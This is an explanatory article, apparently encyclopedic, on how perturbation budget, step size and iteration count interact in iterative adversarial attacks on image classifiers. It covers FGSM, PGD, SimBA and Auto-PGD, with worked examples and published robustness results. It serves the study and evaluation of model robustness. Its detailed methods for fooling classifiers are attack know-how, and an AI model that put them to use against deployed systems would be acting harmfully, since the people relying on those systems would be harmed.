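# Perturbation budget and iteration count in iterative adversarial attacks

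## How iterative attacks work

An iterative adversarial attack tries to make a machine-learning model err by changing an input in small steps. Each step moves the input in a direction that should make a mistake more likely, and the total change stays within a bound ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget. The other two parameters are the step size α, which is the distance the input moves in one step, and the iteration count N, which is the number of steps. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can take derivatives with respect to them.

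An adversarial example is an altered input that fools the model. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and then, after a change too faint to see, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (figures reproduced in the University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024). Formally, an adversarial example of an image x is an image x + δ, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε and changes the classifier's label. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* by Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) adds that the definition is meaningful only if the model classified x correctly to begin with.

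The attacks described here are white-box attacks, which assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. This is a strong assumption, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that its main purpose is to test a system against the worst case.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier turns an image into one score per class (a "logit") and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the model errs when the margin falls below zero. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class.

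An attack adjusts the image to raise the loss while holding the network's parameters fixed, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

Cross-entropy loss and margin usually move together, but not always. With ten classes, an input whose true class has probability 0.2 is still classified correctly if the other nine classes share the rest equally. An input whose true class has probability 0.45 is misclassified if another class has probability 0.5, even though its loss is lower. Some attacks therefore optimize a difference of scores instead of cross-entropy.

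### What ε measures

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 therefore lets every value in the image change at once by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

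The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 bound limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image. The usual bounds are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2; *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022), for example, takes both from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. The two bounds allow different sets of images. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 bound, whereas an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 can change one value by half its full range, far over the ℓ∞ bound, and leave the rest unchanged.

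The units of ε also vary. In some papers, ε = 8 means 8 levels out of 255. In others, ε applies to the image after preprocessing has rescaled it, so the same number can represent a different visible change.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Suppose the loss were a linear function of the image. Then each value would contribute to the loss independently, and the best attack within an ℓ∞ bound would push every value as far as the bound allows, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

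$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss and y is the true label. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitudes, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. The ℓ2 variant, described in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), keeps the relative magnitudes. It divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm and moves the input a distance ε in that direction.

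The linear picture also explains how invisible changes to an image can greatly change a model's output. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts its output by εmn, so the shift grows with image size even when ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a linear model for which FGSM is the exact optimum. Their model had a 1.6% error rate when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 (on a 0–1 scale) raised that to 99%.

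*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined deep networks along the line from an input to its FGSM counterpart and found that the two ends lie in different linear regions, with more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The gradient at the starting image therefore no longer matches the gradient further along the line. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are consistent with this. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the Inception v3 classifier on 50,000 images. FGSM halved its accuracy at ε = 2 levels, but accuracy then stayed roughly level as the perturbation budget increased sixteenfold to ε = 32.

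### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient afresh and step again. Kurakin and colleagues did this with steps of one level, under the name "basic iterative method", with an iteration count tied to ε by a simple rule. It produced more errors than FGSM for every ε below 48. The version now standard is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack:

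$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

If a step carries the image outside the allowed region, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest point inside. For ℓ∞, Π clips each value to within ε of its original. For ℓ2, it shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. Implementations also clip to the valid pixel range. The attack is called projected gradient descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to climbing the loss. FGSM is the special case of a single step from x with α = ε.

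A two-pixel image is enough to work an update by hand. Let x = (100, 150) in levels, and take a linear classifier with two classes and the margin

$$m(p_1, p_2) = 0.04\,p_2 - 0.01\,p_1 - 4.5$$

At x the margin is 6 − 1 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the model classifies x correctly. Suppose the budget is ε = 8 and the step size is α = 3. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second both raise the loss, so the first two steps reach (103, 147) and (106, 144). The margin drops to 0.35 and then to 0.20.

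The third update is the first to need the projection. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient at (106, 144) is about (0.0045, −0.018). The signs are (+1, −1), so the step moves to (109, 141). But the first pixel must stay between 92 and 108 and the second between 142 and 158, so clipping gives (108, 142), where the margin is 0.10. Every later step is clipped back to this point. The margin is still positive, so the attack has failed. More iterations cannot help on a linear model, because this corner, which FGSM would have reached in one step, has the lowest margin in the allowed square.

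Raising ε to 11 does cause an error. The corner moves to (111, 139), where the margin is −0.05, and PGD with α = 3 reaches it on the fourth step. The margin reaches zero at ε = 10, which is the original margin of 0.5 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05. This value is the input's minimum distance, ε*. Real networks lack such a formula because their gradients change from point to point, which is also why repeated steps help when attacking them.

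### Starts, targets and scoring

PGD often begins at a random point inside the allowed region instead of at x itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that PGD is otherwise nearly identical to the basic iterative method, so running both adds little. A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point, in case the first run got stuck. An input usually counts as robust only if every step of every restart fails, as in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

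The attack described so far is untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and lowers the loss on that label. Kurakin and colleagues wanted targets because ImageNet contains many near-duplicate classes, and mistaking one breed of sled dog for another is an uninteresting error. They targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

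Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation for a network of realistic size, so evaluators run an attack and report the accuracy that remains, which is an upper bound on the true value. This bound can be loose. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, but at ε = 8 its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Results also depend on the software. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch testing library, runs a targeted attack with three implementations of PGD, using the same ε, step size and iteration count. Two succeeded on all five test images and the third on only one. Five images are too few to judge the libraries, but the difference shows that an attack's name and settings don't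 fully determine its strength.

Adversarial training defends a network by attacking the current images at each training step and then adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. In the MNIST example of the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, this cut a small network's error under PGD at ε = 0.1 from about 71% to 2.8%.

### The two roles of ε

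Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of a model's robustness, and ε has a different place in each:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\,:\,x+\delta \text{ fools the model}} \|\delta\|\Big]$$

The first is the average worst-case loss within a given ε. The second is the average size of the smallest perturbation that works, which must be found without a given ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of over 100 attack implementations, divides attacks the same way into "fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm" families. PGD is a fixed-budget attack.

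The threat model for a robustness evaluation states in advance what the attacker can do, including the maximum perturbation size ε. An attack counts as a success only if it stays within that limit. If a defence is said to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a perturbation of length 1.6 does not refute the claim. An attacker also gets no extra credit for staying well below the limit. The best ε for the evaluation is therefore the one in the threat model, although people can still dispute that choice, and some choices are plainly bad. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a 0–1 scale. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so such a figure can only reflect a weak attack.

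If the goal is the least visible change, the best ε is the input's minimum distance ε*. This was 10 levels for the two-pixel image, and would have been 5 for an image with half the margin under the same classifier. Because ε* varies between images, no single value is best for a whole dataset. A single PGD run is also poorly suited to finding ε*, because its objective doesn't favour smaller perturbations and, unless someone stops it, it keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped.

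Cinà and colleagues define the attack success rate at ε as the share of inputs for which the attack found a working perturbation no larger than ε. The robust accuracy at any ε therefore follows from each input's ε*, the size of the smallest working perturbation found, and the median ε* is the bound at which half the attacks succeed. A success rate at one bound doesn't determine the individual ε* values. For example, the success rate at 8/255 gives the share of inputs whose ε* is at most 8/255, but not how far below 8/255 those values are.

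"Budget" often means ε, but it can also mean computation. *AttackBench* uses both "perturbation budget" and "query budget", Doldo and colleagues call their ceiling on PGD steps an "iteration budget", and *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) refers to a budget of iterations to divide among images. "Compute budget" is a clearer name for all the computational limits. A compute budget also differs from the iteration count, because restarts multiply the computation and some attacks call the model several times per iteration. The strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on handwritten digits took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, which required up to 2,000 gradient evaluations per image, while their basic attack needed 40. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 0.3.

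## How budget, step size and iteration count limit one another

The perturbation budget ε only sets the maximum change to an image. How much the image changes also depends on the step size and the iteration count. If these are too small, the attack tests a smaller budget than the one its users report.

### The reach condition

Take PGD under an ℓ∞ bound, starting from the original image. Each step moves a value up or down by α, so after N steps no value can be more than Nα from where it began. The projection also keeps it within ε. Together these give

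$$|x^{N}_i - x_i| \le \min(\varepsilon,\; N\alpha)$$

The right-hand side is the effective perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, α = 1/255 and N = 4, it is 4/255. The projection never takes effect, so the attack would return exactly the same image if ε were 16/255 or 100/255. A success rate reported "at 8/255" is therefore the rate for an attack at 4/255, and a weak one, because it uses every step just to reach that distance. To make the whole of ε available, N must be at least ε/α, which is the reach condition. It also holds for ℓ2 if every step has length α, because the total displacement can't exceed the sum of the step lengths.

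With a random start, each value begins anywhere within ε of its original, and the best place for it may be the opposite face of the allowed box. Crossing from one face to the other takes 2ε/α steps, or 16 in this example. Four steps are enough only for values that start within 4 levels of the favourable face, which is about a quarter of them if the start is uniform. The shortfall is also harder to notice because some values start close to a face by chance. The finished perturbation can therefore measure nearly 8/255 even though most values had too few steps to reach the face the gradient was moving them toward.

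An attack's reach, αN, is only an upper limit on how far it moves, because steps can cancel. If a value goes up at one step and down by the same amount at the next, the two iterations produce no net change. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD over a wide range of ε and found that some standard step sizes left the effective budget well below ε. They chose a new step size by treating the steps as a random walk, in which the distance covered grows with √N instead of N. For ℓ2 this gives α = ε/√N, which they doubled to add a margin. At N = 100 the doubled step is ε/5, twenty times the ε/100 that would be enough if every step went in the same direction. They acknowledge that the random-walk assumption is almost certainly false and use it only as a rough guide.

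Their ℓ∞ rule is meant to make the largest change to any pixel value equal ε. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the assumption behind the rule implies that a typical value changes by less than half of ε. A perturbation can therefore have an ℓ∞ norm of exactly ε and still leave much of the permitted change unused.

By Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb, the number of iterations an attack needs is generally proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size, as in the reach condition. For ε = 8/255 and steps of one level, the reach condition requires only 8 iterations, but their typical figures are much higher, and they expect convergence in under 100 or 1,000.

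### Conventions for the step size

Many researchers avoid a shortfall by making α a fixed fraction of ε. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses α = ε/4 with 20 steps from a random start and describes this step size as consistent with common evaluation protocols. The PGD defaults in Torchattacks, an attack library, have the same ratio: ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps, also from a random start. The documentation's usage example halves α to 1/255 but keeps the 10 steps, which isn't enough to cross the box. The library also doesn't rescale α when a user changes ε, so if a user raises ε to 32/255 and keeps the other defaults, the attack can move each value at most 20 levels from its starting point.

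Another convention sets α = ε/N, so that the steps add up to exactly ε. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) does this with ten steps and no random start, and *DeepProv* (2025) does it in an attack with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. This choice meets the reach condition with no slack. With ten plain sign steps, a value that moves the wrong way once can end at most 0.8ε from its starting point. Raising N doesn't extend the reach, because α shrinks in proportion.

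| Settings | Total travel, Nα | Steps to reach ε from the original | Steps to cross the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ε/4, N = 20 | 5ε | 4 | 8 |
| α = ε/4, N = 10 | 2.5ε | 4 | 8 |
| α = ε/8, N = 10 | 1.25ε | 8 | 16 |
| α = ε/10, N = 10 | ε | 10 | 20 |

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 43 models with fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, using three different losses. For each loss, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. A step of 2ε is the largest that makes sense for plain ℓ∞ PGD, because it can move each coordinate from anywhere in its allowed range to either end, so the attack jumps between corners of the ℓ∞ box. Steps of this size worked best on some defences that obscure the gradient. No fixed step size was best on every model, which is one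 reason Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD, an attack that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.

Small steps can slow convergence even when the attack has enough iterations to cover the necessary distance. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves a convergence result for PGD under an ℓ2 bound, assuming a sufficiently wide network, a small ε and a small α. With high probability, the attack comes close to a local optimum on the edge of the ball within a number of iterations proportional to 1/α². Halving α therefore doubles the number of steps needed to cover a given distance but quadruples this bound. A smaller α also guarantees a final point closer to the optimum. Because the theorem gives an upper bound, a real attack may converge much sooner.

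### The basic iterative method

The 2016 basic iterative method already had a reach rule built in. For its one-level steps, Kurakin and colleagues set

$$N = \min(\varepsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\varepsilon)$$

with ε in levels. This gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose the rule heuristically, to get the image to the edge of the allowed region at a manageable cost. The method starts from the original image, so it needs only ε steps, and the rest are spare. The spare steps amount to 25% of ε up to ε = 16, but there are never more than four of them. At ε = 128 the rule gives 132 steps, a margin of about 3%.

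On the 50,000 ImageNet images, the iterative method outperformed FGSM only until ε = 48, where it stopped improving. FGSM continued to gain, and accuracy under it fell almost to zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's coarse perturbations, which at that size make the picture unrecognizable even to people. The iterative perturbations are finer and don't always end on the border of the allowed region, so part of the extra ε went unused even though the attack had enough steps to reach the border. The experiment doesn't show how much of this happened because some steps cancelled out and few were spare, and how much because the attack settled at a poor point.

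A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that reach wasn't the main obstacle at moderate ε. Kurakin and colleagues drew 102 random images for each setting and measured accuracy under the basic method and under their targeted version, which aims at the least likely class, using the same α and N for both.

| ε (levels) | N from the rule | Accuracy, basic method | Accuracy, least-likely-class method |
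|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 10 | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 20 | 28.4% | 1.0% |

The samples differ from row to row and between methods, so small differences mean little, but the gap at ε = 16 is far too large to be explained by sampling. Nearly every image in the targeted sample had an adversarial example that 20 one-level steps could reach, yet the basic method left 28.4% of its own sample correctly classified. Only the objective differed between the two attacks, so the objective accounts for the gap.

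### Linear classifiers and the source of later gains

As the two-pixel example showed, one full step of size ε is already optimal on a two-class linear classifier, so later iterations don't improve the attack. For any ℓp bound, that step lowers the margin by ε‖w‖_q, where w is the weight vector and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under an ℓ∞ bound, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and under an ℓ2 bound it is the Euclidean length of w.

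The minimum distance follows directly. Godfrey and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{|w^{T}x + b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

where the numerator is the size of the classifier's output at x. In ℓ∞ this gives the 10 levels already found for the two-pixel image. In ℓ2 the same image has an ε* of 0.5/0.0412, or about 12.1 levels. With more than two classes the result holds for the margin against one fixed rival, since the strongest rival can change along the way.

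In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested a real linear detector of Android malware with an attack that could only add objects to an app. The detector still caught 58% of the samples when the attack could add 5 objects, and none when it could add 25. The gradient was constant and the attack showed no sign of failure, so the size of the permitted change determined the result.

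It follows that, for an attack that starts at the original image and already has enough reach, any gain over one full step must come from curvature, meaning that the gradient changes direction along the way. (Many networks are piecewise linear, so the change happens between one linear region and the next.) Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, turn this into a measurement. They take the largest drop in margin that the gradient at the original image predicts, L = ε‖g‖_q, as their unit, and write the margin that remains after an attack as

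$$m = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho$$

Here λ is the original margin, κ is how far the actual one-step drop falls short of the prediction, and ρ, called drift, is the additional drop that the iterative attack achieves over the single step. The model withstands the attack if m is positive. In the two-pixel case at ε = 8, L is 0.4, λ is 1.25, and κ and ρ are both zero, so m is 0.25, which is a margin of 0.10 in the original units.

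For real networks ρ can be large. Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, at an ℓ2 bound of 0.25. They used step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts for each. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correctly classified images under the 10-step attack and 8.4% under the 200-step attack. Ten steps of ε/4 add up to 2.5ε, so the shorter attack could reach any point in the ball but hadn't found the worst ones. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points.

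Since λ and κ don't depend on N, the two attacks differ only in ρ. Across the 42 encoders, median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with later loss, while the survival rate after 10 steps had a correlation of almost exactly zero. A large early gain over the single step therefore suggests that more iterations will strengthen the attack, and a high survival rate isn't evidence against this.

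### SimBA, an attack without projection

Not every iterative attack has a separate ε. SimBA, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, sees only the model's output probabilities and has no gradient to follow. It picks a random direction, such as one colour value of one pixel, and tries adding a fixed step s. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it tries subtracting s, and if that fails too it discards the direction. (Guo and colleagues write ε for this step, which invites confusion with the perturbation budget.)

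SimBA never uses a direction twice, and all its directions are perpendicular to one another. The squared lengths of the steps therefore add up, and after T steps

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le s\sqrt{T}$$

The step size and the iteration count now together limit the perturbation. Halving the step size s allows four times as many steps within the same ℓ2 limit. PGD's steps can all point the same way, so halving its step size α only doubles the number of steps that fit within a given total distance.

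Smaller steps also reduce the probability more within the same ℓ2 limit. Guo and colleagues found that the average fall in probability per step is almost linear in the step size. If that holds throughout an attack, halving the step size and taking four times as many steps produces about twice the total fall at the same ℓ2 length, but requires about four times as many queries. An attacker with few queries should take larger steps and accept a larger perturbation.

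In the ImageNet experiment, the step size s was 0.2 on a 0–1 scale and the iteration count T was at most 10,000, so the bound on the perturbation was 20. The average perturbation was 3.98, which corresponds to roughly 400 accepted steps. The attack succeeded on 98.6% of images and used 1,665 queries on average.

### Three causes of failure

An attack can leave an image correctly classified because its steps couldn't take it far enough from the original image, because it searched the perturbation ball poorly, or because the ball contains no adversarial example. More iterations always help with the first problem and sometimes with the second, but they can't help if there is no adversarial example to find.

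If an attack's total reach, Nα, is too small compared with ε, the fix is to raise α or N. This can be checked before the run, but the check assumes that each step really has length α. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence whose original test used 50 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.031, for a nominal reach of 0.5, about sixteen times ε. The attack's code multiplied α by the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the gradients were so small that the image hardly changed. With normalized steps and 100 iterations, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

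The defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which combines several networks and trains them to differ, is a borderline case. Its original PGD test took ten steps of ε/10. Pintor and colleagues reproduced this with α = 0.003 and ε = 0.031, so the image could move by at most 0.030, and found a robust accuracy of 48%. With 100 steps it was zero. The missing 0.001 can hardly explain this drop, but steps that cancelled one another may have reduced the attack's reach by much more, and the attack also had no iterations left to improve its position. Extra steps fix both problems, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. An adversarially trained model in the same study also had 48% robust accuracy, but after 100 steps of 0.03, with no sign that the attack had failed to converge.

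When an attack optimises poorly inside the ball, the right remedy depends on why the search went wrong. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and flag a run if it improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten iterations. Such a run needs more iterations or a larger step. If the loss has gone flat without success, a restart or a different loss is more likely to help. In defensive distillation, the softmax had saturated and the gradient was numerically zero, so changing α or N could not help. Attacking the raw scores instead cut robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. Another defence made the gradient very noisy. Its original test used 50 steps of 0.003 at ε = 0.031, enough to cross the ball, and gave a robust accuracy of 67%. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, raised the iteration count and kept the best point instead of the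 last one. This lowered robust accuracy to 9%.

Keeping the best point matters because an attack can fool the model at one step and no longer fool it at a later one. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular libraries, including Torchattacks, returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model. With such code, running more iterations can make a successful attack fail.

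If ε is smaller than ε*, the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example, the ε-ball contains no adversarial example, and no choice of step size α or iteration count N will work. The attacker can raise ε unless the evaluation's threat model fixes it, in which case the failure needs no remedy and the image counts as robust.

Raising ε is also a useful test of the attack, provided that α or N rises with it. Carlini and colleagues advise that the success rate should never fall as ε grows, and that an attack with no bound should always succeed, since it could turn the image into one of another class. A fall, as happened with one set of X-ray images, therefore suggests that the attack is at fault. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on ten images for each of six published robust models, and on each model at least two of the ten attacks failed. Ten images are too few for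 a reliable failure rate, but only faulty optimisation can explain these failures. Success at a larger ε is less informative, because the nearest adversarial example may lie outside the original ball, or the larger ball may just be easier to search.

Only a proof can show that an image that survives an attack has no adversarial example within ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an exact verifier on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The verifier found an adversarial example for every test image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which PGD had failed. For every test image on two of the networks, it either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists within ε. Carlini and colleagues caution that such verification is often intractable even for networks of modest size. So for most large models, an image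 that survives a well-run attack may be robust at that ε, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

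## How many iterations an attack needs at a fixed budget

When ε and the step size are fixed, the first few iterations usually cause most of the drop in robust accuracy. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked a seven-step PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. After each step, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of pixel values whose change had reached ε.

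| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 65.5% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| Values at the bound | 31.7% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

The second step broke another 12.7% of the images, and the seventh only 0.2%.

### Why success levels off

Part of the explanation is that once a value reaches the bound, the projection cancels every further step in the same direction, so each iteration changes less of the image. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much one step can raise the loss. This limit shrinks in proportion to how far the perturbation moves, though a large movement may still gain nothing. Their attack, which follows the raw gradient instead of its sign, had only 70.6% of values at the bound after seven steps, yet it reduced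 robust accuracy to 42.9%, slightly lower than PGD did. After one step, robust accuracy was 55.7% under their attack and 65.5% under PGD, though the two attacks began from different points. The update rule therefore affected the speed of the attack much more than its final result.

The attack also breaks the easy images first. If it keeps its best result, robust accuracy after N steps is the share of images it has not broken in the first N steps. These remaining images are harder to break on average, and some have no adversarial example within ε.

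The loss also flattens as iterations increase. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

That conjecture now looks too strong. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss soon levelled off for all but the smallest steps, and at every step size it ended below Auto-PGD's. A flat curve therefore shows that one attack has stopped making progress, but another may still reach a higher loss. Some curves also don't flatten early, and a few models collapse only under long attacks, which is why evaluators often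 double the iteration count as a check.

### The step at which each image fails

Doldo and colleagues counted the attack steps separately for each image. They ran PGD on 12 defended models from RobustBench (five for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-100 and three for CIFAR-10), starting from the original image, with a step size of α = ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 iterations. The perturbation budget ε was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

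When PGD succeeded on an image, it took a median of 3 steps on eleven of the twelve defended models, 2 on the twelfth, and 3 on an undefended ImageNet network. The defences greatly reduced the number of images on which PGD succeeded, but those images took about as many steps as they did on a model with no defence.

Three steps of ε/4 can change a value by at most 0.75ε, so at least half of the broken images had an adversarial example within three-quarters of the perturbation budget.

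A minority of images needed many more iterations. The model with a median of 2 had a mean of 8.0, and Doldo and colleagues mention images that need thousands. Such images seldom affect robust accuracy much. On ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet model, the mean was 3.61 iterations, which implies that at most 2.6% of the broken images needed 100 or more. Stopping after 99 iterations would have raised the measured robust accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

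Durgule recorded the step at which each image failed for three copies of one small network, trained on the 28 × 28 greyscale clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 on a 0–1 scale. For each copy, Durgule ran one 20-step PGD attack from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. With an attack budget of ε = 0.1, failures on the ordinary copy peaked sharply at the first update. On the copy trained at 0.1, some images failed early and others withstood many steps. On the copy trained at 0.2, a large group survived the whole attack.

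Durgule concludes that failure steps separate strong models from weak ones better than average loss does. The two adversarially trained copies had similar loss curves, yet their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the published failure steps are for ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. At that ε, about 85% of the correctly classified images survived the attack on one copy and 89% on the other, so the scattered failures on the weaker copy involve only about one image in seven. Failure steps at ε = 0.2 would test the claim much better. The study also covers only one small network and one simple dataset.

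### Cycles in runs that fail

Resistant images use most of the computation because a standard attack on them runs to the last iteration. Doldo and colleagues found that many of these runs cycle through the same points. The two-pixel attack at ε = 8 ended in the shortest possible cycle, because its fourth step returned the image to (108, 142), where the third had left it.

Longer cycles appear when the best value for a pixel lies between two values the steps can reach. With ε = 8 and steps of 2 levels, a pixel's change can be 0, ±2, ±4, ±6 or ±8. If the loss peaks at +7, the gradient points up at +6 and down at +8, and the pixel alternates between the two values indefinitely.

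Once a run revisits a point, further steps are useless. In PGD with a fixed step size, the next perturbation depends only on the current one, so the update is a function F:

$$\delta^{t+1} = F(\delta^{t})$$

Suppose the perturbation at step t equals the one at an earlier step s. Then

$$\delta^{t+1} = F(\delta^{t}) = F(\delta^{s}) = \delta^{s+1}$$

and the same holds for every later step, so the run repeats the stretch from s to t for ever. The attack has already tested every point on that stretch. None of them fooled the model, or the attack would have stopped there.

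This proof fails if anything besides the current point affects the next one. With momentum, the next point also depends on the previous movement. A step size that changes during the run also invalidates the proof, as does a randomized defence that gives different gradients for the same image. A random start doesn't, because only the first point is random. A cycle rules out success only in that run. Another start might still reach an adversarial example, so a cycle doesn't prove that the image is robust.

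If we ignore clipping to the valid pixel range, each value's change can take only nine levels when α = ε/4, so every run must eventually repeat. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 9^3072 combinations, so only experiments can show whether runs repeat within a useful number of steps.

Attacks often enter a cycle, though sometimes late. On Carmon2019, the CIFAR-10 network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, one run entered a two-point cycle after 845 iterations and another entered a four-point cycle after 934. Doldo and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients in a two-point cycle settled near 0.7, so about 15% of the signs flipped at each step. The other signs stayed the same, so the values they applied to must have been stuck at a limit.

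Doldo and colleagues detect cycles by storing a short hash of each perturbation. They stop the run when a hash recurs or the model misclassifies the input. On all 12 models, this method gave exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD. The ordinary runs also stopped at the first success, so the savings below come entirely from stopping at cycles.

| Models | Iterations saved | Median steps on resistant images |
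|---|---|---|
| Four of the five ImageNet models | 90–92% | 72–88 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem (ImageNet) | 42% | 578 |
| XCiT-L12 and WRN-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 96% | 37 and 34 |
| Improving_edm and Improving_trades (CIFAR-100) | 2% | 1,000 |
| Carmon2019 (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 442 |
| XCiT-L12 and R18_ddpm (CIFAR-10) | 95–96% | 40 and 33 |

The two CIFAR-100 models on which the attack rarely cycled come from the same earlier paper. On most of their resistant images, the attack ran all 1,000 iterations without repeating a point, so a longer run might still succeed. Checking for cycles added at most 2% to the running time even on these models, and with a limit of 100 iterations it saved 20–60% on several models.

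### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

When PGD bounces between two points, its steps are too large for its current position. Auto-PGD addresses this by shrinking its steps. Croce and Hein designed it in 2020 to correct what they saw as three weaknesses of PGD: its step size is fixed, it proceeds the same way whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000, and it doesn't adjust when the loss stops rising.

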